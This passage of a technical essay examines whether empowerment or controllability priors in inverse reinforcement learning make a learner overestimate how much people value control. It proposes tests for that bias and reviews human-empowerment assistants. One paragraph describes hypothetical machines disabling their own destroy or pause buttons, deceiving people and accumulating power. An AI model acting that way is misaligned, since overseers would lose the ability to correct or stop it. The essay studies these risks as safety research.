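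*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), a follow-up with subjects in France and Japan, examines three possible motives behind this premium: a desire for power over others, for independence from them, or for self-reliance, which means carrying out one's own decision. Subjects in both countries valued control for itself, and self-reliance was the only significant motive.

These experiments are good evidence that m is nonzero for at least one kind of control. They are weaker support for a prior based on empowerment or POWER, because the premium depends on who makes the decision, while those measures depend on how many outcomes are within reach. For example, adding a second door at the hub could double the reachable outcomes without changing who makes the decision.

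Evidence about the number of options comes from *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game that starts with water, fire, earth and air. Players combine two elements at a time and sometimes get a new one, up to a total of 720. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analyzed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help produce directly. "Human" scores 83 and "alien" scores 1. (This is a count of useful combinations, not the information measure used elsewhere.)

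For each attempt, Brändle and colleagues compared the pair of elements the player chose with a random pair the player could have chosen. They estimated each pair's empowerment with neural networks that predicted which combinations would work and what they would make. In a regression on these comparisons, the coefficient was 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for a preference for rarely used elements. Players might just have picked combinations that were likely to succeed, so the researchers also matched successful choices with successful alternatives and failures with failures. In this analysis they calculated empowerment from the game's actual rules, and its coefficient was 0.08, smaller but still clearly positive.

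Brändle and colleagues conclude that players have an intrinsic drive for empowerment. However, the natural aim of the game is to discover elements, and a player with that aim has an instrumental reason to make "human" before "alien." Matching the pairs on immediate success doesn't remove this reason, because the benefit comes from later discoveries. In a smaller version called *Tiny Alchemy*, 97 participants earned money for new elements, which made empowering elements a means to payment. The coefficient there was 0.30, close to that for unpaid players. The game therefore shows that people notice and pursue options, but not whether they would still want them if there were nothing left to discover.

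Another version, *Tiny Pixels*, had the same rules as *Tiny Alchemy* but scrambled the pictures and replaced the names with nonsense words. The 98 people who played it showed no preference for empowering elements (the coefficient was −0.05). A prior computed from the game's rules would assign each element the same empowerment in both versions, but only players who could guess what the elements might produce could act on it. Even if people like control, a prior based on the true dynamics may favor the wrong states.

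### Rewards that suit a limited agent

Another argument for rewarding control is that it can help an agent that doesn't plan well. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reward an agent tries to accumulate from the standard by which its designer, or evolution, judges its life. If F is that standard, or fitness, the best reward function is

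r* = the r that maximizes E[F(history of an agent that learns and acts on r)],

averaged over the environments the agent might face. An agent with unlimited foresight could simply use F as its reward. A limited agent may do better with a reward for something that usually leads to fitness.

In the version of the hub example where room A contains a single meal, worth 1, and the hub has a bench, an agent might look only one step ahead and always move to the state with the highest reward. With no reward for the hub, the hub and the closet are tied, so the agent gets the meal half the time. With a reward of 0.5 for the hub, the agent goes there and then always moves on to the meal, because the meal is worth more than the bench.

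An IRL method would be right to infer a reward of 0.5 for this agent's hub, which compensates for the agent's short sight. But it would be a mistake to give the same reward to an agent that plans further ahead. With γ = 0.9, a far-sighted agent in the hub would get 5 for staying on the bench forever and 1.4 for going to the meal, so it would never eat. Any hub reward above 0.1 has this effect.

If people evolved to like control because it helped limited planners survive, that liking may be as real as hunger. Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. They place all rewards on a continuum according to how directly each relates to evolutionary success. So a preference for control isn't a mistake just because it began as a means to something else. But showing that the preference is real doesn't settle whether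 a machine should copy it, which depends on what the machine is for.

### Whose control the reward pays for

After ordinary IRL, a machine acts in the demonstrator's place. A reward R(s) for being in the hub doesn't specify who should be there. This omission doesn't matter if the machine replaces the person entirely, but it causes trouble when both are present.

Suppose a person gets a reward of 1 per step for being in the hub, because she likes having two doors open to her. She doesn't care where the machine is. The hub has space for only one of them, and the other waits in the closet.

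During the demonstrations, the person was the acting agent, so "the acting agent is in the hub" and "the person is in the hub" were always true together. A learner with a separate weight for each statement can therefore learn only that the weights add up to 1. With a neutral normal prior, it gives each a weight of 0.5. If the prior mean is instead h for the acting agent's weight, to reward its control, and still 0 for the person's, the weights become (1 + h)/2 for the acting agent and (1 − h)/2 for the person. Once the machine acts, the acting agent's weight applies to the machine's position.

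| | Person's true reward | R(s) applied to the machine | Two weights, h = 0 | Two weights, h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the hub | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Machine in the hub | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With R(s), the machine takes the hub. With two weights and a neutral prior, it is indifferent between taking the hub and leaving it to the person. Any positive h makes it take the hub. The learner could be right that the person likes control and still produce a machine that takes it away from her.

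The conflict would disappear if the hub could hold both of them. But money, keys and positions of authority often can't be shared this way, and neither can the decision right in Bartling and colleagues' experiment. If people value self-reliance, they would lose something if a machine took over their decisions, even if it decided exactly as they would have.

### A liking with limits

A person may also like control only up to a point. Suppose having two options is worth 1 per step to her, and further options add nothing. The learner assumes that reward is proportional to empowerment. It has observed her only in places with one or two exits, so it infers a reward of 1 per bit, which fits all its observations.

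If we add a control room with 16 exits, and room A is worth 3 per step, the person would choose room A, because the control room is worth only 1 to her. The learned reward gives the control room 4, so a machine acting for her would choose it instead. More demonstrations from the old environment wouldn't correct this, because none of them would include more than 1 bit of empowerment.

A liking for control may also wear off. Players of *Little Alchemy 2* were drawn to empowering elements, but they stopped after an average of 158 attempts, having found 51 elements, and only nine found all 720. A state reward with no term for satiety or elapsed time can't represent such a limit.

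People often give up options on purpose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices for vacations. An assistant that protected the family's options above all would interfere with that decision.

### Increasing the person's control instead

That example is a warning about the paper's own proposal, which is to make the human's empowerment the machine's objective. The proposal avoids the shared-hub problem by specifying whose control counts. The machine gets credit only for how much the person's actions affect what happens later, not for its own options.

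The paper's main theorem connects this objective to what the person wants. Let 𝓔 be the person's effective empowerment, added up over time with discounting, and let J be the average reward the person obtains, where the average covers all the reward functions the person might have. Then, for γ close enough to 1,

√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) · J.

Here e is about 2.718 and β is the rationality of a Boltzmann human. The proof first shows that, over a long horizon, where people end up depends on what they want, so their actions can't carry more information about the distant future than about their goals. It then shows that a Boltzmann human's actions reveal a goal only to the extent that the choice of action affects reward. High empowerment therefore requires a certain amount of reward.

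The result gives a lower bound on J, which has a maximum of 1. With β = 1 and 𝓔 = 0.01, J must be at least 0.27. With β = 10, the bound falls to 0.027, so the guarantee is weaker for a more rational person. Raising empowerment raises the bound, but J itself could fall as long as it stays above the new bound.

The theorem also assumes the person can eventually reach every state, which is true of the hub example only if the agent is sometimes returned to a random state. More importantly for controllability priors, it assumes the person's possible rewards are uniformly distributed over the states. The paper notes that the argument can work for other priors, but that the objective would generally need a correction term to favor the states people are more likely to want.

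To see why, suppose an assistant can open the way to either the hub or the closet, and each person wants to end up in exactly one of the three final states. If all three are equally popular, opening the hub helps two-thirds of people. If 80% want the closet, it helps only 20%. The hub offers 1 bit of empowerment and the closet none, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment opens the hub in both cases. The correction term would have to account for people's preference for the closet. The method's guarantee therefore depends on a reward prior, even though the method doesn't infer an individual's reward.

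The approach did well in tests with simulated people. In one layout of *Overcooked*, a two-player cooking game, the human and the assistant scored 91 with the empowerment objective, 39 when the assistant inferred a reward, and 69 when it acted at random. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants based on language models. Its method uses the model's uncertainty to identify important decision points in a program and trains the assistant to help the programmer reach them.

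### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham also want a machine to increase human power, which they measure by the goals people can attain. Their estimate allows for people's habits and mistakes, and it assumes that a person prepares for the worst action the machine hasn't ruled out. This assumption gives the machine a reason to make clear commitments.

Because the measure allows for mistakes, more options aren't always better. Suppose each of k buttons fulfills a different goal, and a Boltzmann human with rationality β tries to press the right one. With the exponent ζ on each goal's probability, the best number of buttons is

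k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6. The person's power falls from 1.09 bits with 6 buttons to 0.80 bits with 16, because she presses the wrong one too often. Ordinary empowerment would be 4 bits with 16 buttons and would keep growing with each one added. Heitzig and Potham's measure is therefore limited by the person's errors, not by how much choice she wants.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive most of this formula from axioms. One axiom, neutrality, makes power depend on how attainable the possible goals are, regardless of which goals they are, and has much the same effect as a uniform reward prior. Someone who wants only the closet would again have more measured power at the hub. Heitzig and Potham accept this deliberately because people's goals change and are hard to identify. Their working hypothesis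 is that a machine with no information about anyone's actual goals can be both safe and useful.

There is little experimental support so far. In all five training runs in a gridworld, a robot trained on the 2025 version of the objective learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way without knowing where the person wanted to go.

Heitzig and Potham also list ways the objective could go wrong. A machine that does research to help people might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than they do. It might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs led them to coordinate better. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, and if it judged itself very helpful, it might disable its pause button too. An objective that rewards only human control can give a machine an instrumental reason to protect its own control. Heitzig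 and Potham call for independent red-teaming of the whole approach, partly because training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of how people behave.

### When helping one person costs another

Specifying that a human should have control doesn't determine which human. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that its method could be used to empower one chosen person or, with a change of sign, to handicap a political opponent. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, show that assisting one person can harm others even when nobody intends it.

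The paper models an assistant that serves one user while a bystander pursues goals nearby. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode, is lower than it would be with a reference assistant. A sufficient condition for this is that ηδ is greater than ε. Here η is how many more times the assistant helps the user in a way that reduces the bystander's empowerment than the reference assistant does, δ is the smallest such reduction, and ε is the most the bystander can gain from everything else. The condition mostly just compares losses with gains, but it shows that the outcome depends on the assistant's choices as well as on how cramped the environment is.

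Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each set of abilities. They trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
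|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stopped on the bystander's goal. In others, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user did not need that corner. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander when it came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant did this less because it already modeled the bystander as moving at random.

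The rates depend on the reference, an assistant that acted at random. It sometimes frees a trapped bystander by luck, so part of the measured loss is the absence of accidental help. In the last row, it also freezes the bystander at random, which lowers the standard for the trained assistants. Comparing the two objectives is more informative than looking at either rate alone, because both were tested on the same layouts against the same reference.

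As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions every bystander could take.

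Maximizing a simple sum of people's bits can still mean sacrificing someone. If two people have 1 bit each, taking away one person's only choice and raising the other to 3 bits increases the total from 2 to 3. Under Heitzig and Potham's 2025 objective, the same trade lowers the total. With their preferred setting, a person who can reliably attain X goals contributes −1/X at each moment, so the total would fall from −1/2 − 1/2 = −1 to −1 − 1/8 = −1.125. No gain to the second person could make up for the first person's loss, because the first person's contribution alone would already be −1. Their gridworld had only one person, so it didn't test this rule.

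## How the bias could be tested

No published study appears to test directly whether a controllability prior makes a learner overestimate how much a demonstrator likes control. The closest result is in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), which proves that a neutral, flat prior on rewards can favor some policies over others. In the proof, an agent can stay in one state or move to a second, which has two actions and no exit. A prior that treated the four deterministic policies alike would give each a probability of 1/4. With γ close to 1, the flat prior gives only 1/6 to each of the two policies that stay in the first state, so moving is optimal with probability 2/3, the same as the baseline for the hub.

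Lazzati and Metelli's remedy is a prior computed from the dynamics that makes all deterministic policies equally likely. In the hub example, half of these policies go to the hub, so the baseline would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. If the demonstrator is optimal, the average of the reward functions that fit the demonstrations then gives 1 to each demonstrated action and 0 to every other action in the states the demonstrator visited. An agent with this reward wouldn't stay on a bench in the hub, because nobody demonstrated staying, even if the demonstrator would have loved the bench. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effects of the movement actions in a grid, the learned policy mostly replayed the demonstrated actions. They note that their prior may no longer treat policies equally once the environment changes. They did not study empowerment or any other measure of control.

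The test program below is a proposal. Its numbers for the hub example are predictions from the model, not experimental results.

### Why a correlation with empowerment isn't enough

In the original hub example, the correlation between inferred reward and empowerment can vary widely without any change in behavior, which makes it a poor test for the bias even though it is the obvious one. If the demonstrator wants only room A, the correlation between reward and one-step empowerment across the five states is −0.41. Moving 0.58 units of credit to the hub along the unidentified direction makes it zero, which would hide a real liking for the hub. Moving one unit raises it to 0.24, and it approaches 0.66 as the hub's credit grows without limit.

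All these reward functions differ only by potential shaping on the transitions that can occur, so a correlation may reflect only how an algorithm happened to choose among equivalent reward functions. The correlation can also be accurate, if the demonstrator's favorite room has many exits.

### Distances between reward functions

Skalse and Abate prove that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive rescaling and redistribution. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but not the action's expected reward, and it includes any change to the rewards for impossible transitions. A useful distance should be zero between reward functions that rank all policies in the same order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives this as the reason for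 using pseudometrics, which, unlike ordinary distances, can be zero for two different functions.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It cancels shaping by replacing each reward function R with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Y) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(X, U, Y)],

where X and Y are random states and U is a random action. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

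EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so it can include transitions that are impossible during training but may occur later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may be inaccurate on transitions outside its training data. Its alternative, DARD, replaces the adjustment with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Y′) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(Y, U, Y′)],

where Y is now a state that can follow s, and Y′ is one that can follow s′.

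Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore redistribution. One version replaces the reward with

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the value of a state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This quantity is the advantage of action a under that policy. STARC then scales each function to the same size and measures the distance between them.

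The next table compares two demonstrators from the original hub example. One wants only room A, and the other also likes the hub but behaves the same way. EPIC weights all pairs of states equally, and DARD weights all possible transitions equally. STARC uses a random policy and half the straight-line distance.

| Measure | Original environment | With a bench in the hub |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.47 | 0.47 |
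| DARD | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| STARC | 0 | 0.09 |

STARC correctly gives a distance of zero in the original environment, so a researcher who used the training dynamics would miss the bias. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be applied. DARD is positive in the original environment even though the two reward functions rank all policies identically there. Its last term includes transitions that can't happen, which Skalse and colleagues criticize using their own example.

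The small STARC distance with the bench is more troubling. An agent that also likes the hub stays on the bench forever and earns nothing that the first demonstrator wants, which is the worst possible result. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart under this formula, so 0.09 looks like close agreement. (*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts unrelated functions near 0.5, but half the distance between perpendicular unit vectors is 0.71.)

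Skalse and colleagues do prove that a small distance limits the loss from following the wrong reward:

loss ≤ U × (best return − worst return) × distance.

But U depends on the environment, and here it must be at least 11.7. Gleave and colleagues prove a bound for EPIC that also holds in unseen environments. With uniform weights, this bound exceeds 1,000 in the original hub example, where the largest possible loss is 8.1.

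These measures are more informative on average than in this example. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with the loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the matching version of STARC. Changing how EPIC scales and compares the functions reduced its correlation to 0.05. Estimating a distance from samples is also difficult. For a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the functions correctly, with a related task at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the opposite reward at 1.71.

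A distance also has no direction. It can show that an inferred reward is wrong, but not whether the error favors control.

The alternative is to train or compute a policy for the inferred reward and observe its behavior. Gleave and colleagues point out two ways this can mislead. The policy may fail because the training algorithm failed, even though the reward is right, or it may succeed even though the reward is wrong. For example, if a person prefers A to B to C and the learner infers that they prefer A to C to B, the agent still chooses correctly as long as A is available. Small environments allow exact planning, which removes the first problem. The second requires testing in new environments where the competing explanations predict different choices, such as the hub with a bench.

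### One effect size

The main measure should have a direction and should not change if the learner rescales its rewards. For an inferred reward R̂, let

D = (R̂(H) − R̂(A)) / (best return − worst return),

where both returns are under R̂ in the training environment. The tilt is D under the controllability prior minus the average D over all relabeled copies of that prior. Every copy contains the same bonuses, so the comparison isolates the effect of where the dynamics placed them.

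In the two-step hub example, going to room A beats the closet by 3 under any reward function that fits. With a prior bonus of 1 on the hub, R̂(H) − R̂(A) is 0.64. This difference averages −0.27 over the four possible positions of the bonus, the same as under the neutral prior. The tilt is therefore (0.64 + 0.27)/3, or 0.30, which means the prior has raised the hub relative to room A by 30% of everything at stake in the original episode. A tilt of 0.09 is enough to make the agent indifferent between the bench and room A.

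For methods that assign rewards to actions instead of states, the numerator can be the difference in return between staying on the bench and going on to room A. Shaping can't change that difference when the horizon is unlimited.

### Test 1: draws from the prior

In the first test, which uses no demonstrations, a researcher draws many reward functions from the prior and from its relabeled copies, then computes what an optimal agent would do under each function. The table gives the predictions for the two-step example, where each reward has a normal prior with variance 1.

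| State with a prior bonus of 1 | Agent goes to the hub | Agent in the hub prefers the bench to both rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 33% |
| Hub H | 74% | 63% |
| Room A | 69% | 18% |
| Room B | 69% | 18% |
| Closet C | 27% | 33% |

The middle column barely distinguishes a preference for the hub from a preference for one of its rooms. The baseline is 59% here instead of 2/3 because the hub's own reward counts as much as the room's in such a short episode. The last column distinguishes the two preferences clearly. Its average over the four positions of the bonus is 33%, so a rate well above that would show that the prior favors control before the learner sees any evidence. A prior that only raises the variance of the hub's reward to 4 would give 40%.

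If a method's prior passes this test, any later bias toward power-seeking objectives must come from the method's demonstrator model or from how the method combines the prior with the demonstrations.

### Test 2: moving the hub

Next, the researcher keeps the demonstrator's reward fixed and changes which state gives control. Suppose the door to room B moves from the hub to the closet. An agent in the closet can now stay there or go to room B, while the old hub leads only to room A. The demonstrator still wants room A and still gets there through the old hub.

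Unlike in Qureshi and colleagues' maze test, the learner infers the reward again from new demonstrations after the change.

| R̂(H) − R̂(A) | Two doors at H | One door at H |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prior | −0.27 | 0 |
| Prior bonus of 1 for one-step empowerment | 0.64 | 0 |

With one door, the corridor and room A get equal credit under both priors, because the demonstrator always visits them together. The neutral learner's estimate also changes when the door moves, so a change alone isn't evidence of bias. But the two estimates move in opposite directions, which does matter. The estimate falls by 0.64 under the empowerment prior and rises by 0.27 under the neutral one. If the extra credit stayed with the corridor after the door moved, the corridor's position on the route would explain it better than control would.

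### Test 3: demonstrators who seek, ignore and avoid control

A learner that always infers a positive reward for the hub would be right about some demonstrators, so the third test uses simulated demonstrators whose reward for the hub is 2, 0 or −2, with the other rewards unchanged. All three usually go through the hub, because even the one with a hub reward of −2 does so to reach room A and avoid the closet.

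| R(H) − R(A) | True value | Neutral prior | Bonus of 1 on the hub | Variance of 4 on the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks control | 1 | −0.09 | 0.82 | 1.35 |
| Ignores control | −1 | −0.27 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Avoids control | −3 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.29 |

A positive number means an agent with the inferred reward would stay on the bench. The neutral learner is wrong about the demonstrator that seeks control, and the learner with the bonus is wrong about the other two. Raising the variance gives the right choice for the demonstrators with strong preferences but the wrong choice for the indifferent one.

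The pattern across rows shows which kind of prior a method has. A higher mean shifts all three estimates equally, and a higher variance spreads them out. If a method's estimates had the right average for all three groups, its prior would not be biased in this sense, even if it gave the hub a high reward when the demonstrator did value the hub.

### Test 4: predicting when the agent stays

The fourth test adds the bench and gradually strengthens the prior. The model predicts exactly when the agent should stop going to room A. Let g be the value of the hub route minus that of the closet, and let k be the value of room A minus that of room B. The agent switches to the bench when the prior bonus h exceeds

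h* = (6k − g)/10.

For the three demonstrators above, k is 1 and g is 5, 3 or 1, so the switch should come at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If the prior instead raises the variance v of the hub's reward, the switch comes at

v* = (g + 4k) / (2(g − k)), provided that g is greater than k.

This gives 1.13 for the demonstrator that seeks control and 1.75 for the one that ignores it. No variance is large enough for the one that avoids control.

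Finding these thresholds would be much stronger evidence than observing that some agents stay in the hub. A planning failure could also keep an agent there, but it is unlikely to produce a switch that moves with the demonstrator and the prior in this way. If the agent stayed at every strength of the prior, including zero, the prior would not be the cause.

### Test 5: adding data

More demonstrations should remove some effects of the prior and leave others almost unchanged. The table shows how much of the difference made by an initial bonus of 1 on the hub or on room A remains. "Noisy" means the learner measures each of the two gaps in value with an error of variance 1.

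| Effect of the prior | No data | Noisy data | Exact data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus on the hub: hub compared with room A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Bonus on room A: room A compared with room B | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

The second row checks that the learner responds to evidence. If neither effect shrinks, the method may be fitting the demonstrations badly. If both vanish, something in the method, such as a restriction on the features, must determine the comparison between the hub and room A.

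The researcher can then add demonstrations from the environment with the bench. The demonstrator's choice between the bench and room A measures the missing difference directly, so exact data should remove the remaining tilt. If a tilt remained, it would suggest a problem with the demonstrator model or an error in the inference.

While adding data, the researcher should check that the competing reward functions still fit equally well. Lazzati and colleagues measure compatibility by how much reward a demonstrator gives up compared with an optimal agent. In the two-step example, the noisy demonstrator that ignores control gives up 0.40 under its true reward and under every other reward function with the same two gaps, whatever the hub's share of the credit.

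### Separating the prior from the demonstrator model

A wrong demonstrator model can produce a larger error than the prior, so each test should combine every prior with both correct and incorrect models. For the demonstrator that ignores control, the predicted values of R̂(H) − R̂(A) are:

| Learner's model of the Boltzmann demonstrator | Neutral prior | Bonus of 1 on the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann (correct) | −0.27 | 0.64 |
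| Maximum entropy | −0.30 | 0.61 |
| Boltzmann, but looks only one step ahead | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The true value is −1. With the short-sighted model, even a neutral prior leads the agent to stay on the bench. A researcher who used only this model and a controllability prior would find a strong preference for control and could easily attribute all of it to the prior. Comparing the columns within a row isolates the prior's effect, which is 0.91 in the first two rows and 0.50 in the third, and comparing the rows under the neutral prior isolates the model's effect.

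The incorrect models should also cover a discount factor that is too low, mistaken beliefs about the dynamics, and people who judge a state partly by where it leads.

### Confounds

Demonstrators pass through hubs on the way to almost every goal, so hubs may get credit only because they are on the route. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that states with high potential empowerment lie at the center of the region an agent can reach, so this problem isn't limited to the hub example.

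A researcher could compare each hub with a corridor of the same length that demonstrators visit equally often. For example, two routes could lead to room A, one through a hub with a second exit and one through a corridor. The researcher would randomly block one route in each trial so that demonstrators could not choose between them. Comparing the difference in credit between the hub and the corridor with the same difference under relabeled priors would then measure the effect of control.

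Entering the hub is a poor outcome measure because optimal policies already favor it under a neutral prior. A better measure is whether an agent stays in a state with many options when it could collect a known reward elsewhere, has nothing more to learn, and gains nothing by waiting. The difference is illustrated by Ji and colleagues' example of a hiker, who might climb to a peak to choose among the trails down or might climb up and stay there.

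The test should also include a closet with a panel of light switches and a hub with redundant doors. Together they would show whether the inferred reward tracks empowerment, visits or neither.

### What would count against the hypothesis

The tilt in the hub example follows from arithmetic when there is an explicit bonus and a normal prior, so running that case would only check the software. It is not yet known whether the priors used in practical methods, including those that come from learned features, produce a tilt in environments that weren't designed to show one.

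The researcher should set the criteria in advance. One reasonable threshold is a tilt of 0.05, a little over half the tilt that makes the agent indifferent in the hub example. The result would count against the hypothesis for a given method if the average tilt over many random environments was reliably between −0.05 and 0.05 for each of the three kinds of demonstrator. The test would have to use a correct demonstrator model and a prior as strong as the method normally uses.

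A null result would mean little if the test couldn't detect a bias, so the same experiment should include a prior with a bonus that the researcher adds to the hubs by hand. If that prior produces no tilt either, the test has failed and the hypothesis remains open. A negative tilt would also be informative, since some features and some priors on Q-values should favor the rooms over the hubs.

### Larger environments

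Exact inference soon becomes impractical, and an approximate method may add errors. QVIRL is a suitable replacement because it accepts an explicit reward prior and gave accurate uncertainty estimates in small grids. When Bajgar and colleagues gave it 20 demonstrations of *Pong* as raw pixels, it scored 19.7, and IQ-Learn scored 20.0. However, they train the posterior only where they supply data, and recommend adding trajectories from other policies. For this test, those trajectories would have to include the hubs and benches, because the demonstrators may rarely or never use the benches.

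A researcher can also look for the tilt by checking the learner's calibration. Suppose the researcher draws true rewards from the neutral prior but gives the learner a prior with a bonus of 1 on the hub. In the two-step example, the learner's 90% intervals should contain the hub's true reward only 77% of the time, but room A's about 90% of the time. To check the approximation, the researcher can first draw the true rewards from the learner's own prior. If the intervals are miscalibrated even then, the approximation is at fault.

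A researcher could test learned features with a behavioral foundation model, using Tu and colleagues' comparison of five kinds of features as a template. The test would change only the feature learner and keep the data, the demonstrations and the prior on the weights the same. The researcher would also shuffle the feature vectors among the states, which keeps the vectors but breaks their connection to the dynamics. Based on the earlier hub calculations, small forward-backward models will probably favor hubs and Laplacian features will not. If all five kinds of features gave the same tilt as their shuffled versions, the features would not be responsible for it.

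Two precautions are specific to these models. Least squares can favor the most common states in the data, so the share of data from hubs should be the same in every condition. The researcher should also retrain the features and policies whenever the hub moves, to avoid the failures that Agrawal and colleagues describe in changed environments.

### What the tests could not show about large networks

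These experiments depend on a known reward, a list of states and a prior that the researcher can relabel. A large network trained on human text or feedback typically has none of these. Its training may favor some goals over others, but researchers can't sample goals directly from that tendency or move a bonus from one state to another. Finding a bias in small environments would show that one mechanism can work, but not whether it operates in a large network or how strong it would be there.

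Even after a null result, the network might still seek control as a means to something else, or because its training data presented useful steps as goals. Observing it in new situations would provide evidence about its behavior, but a reward prior is only one of many possible reasons it might stay in a position of control.
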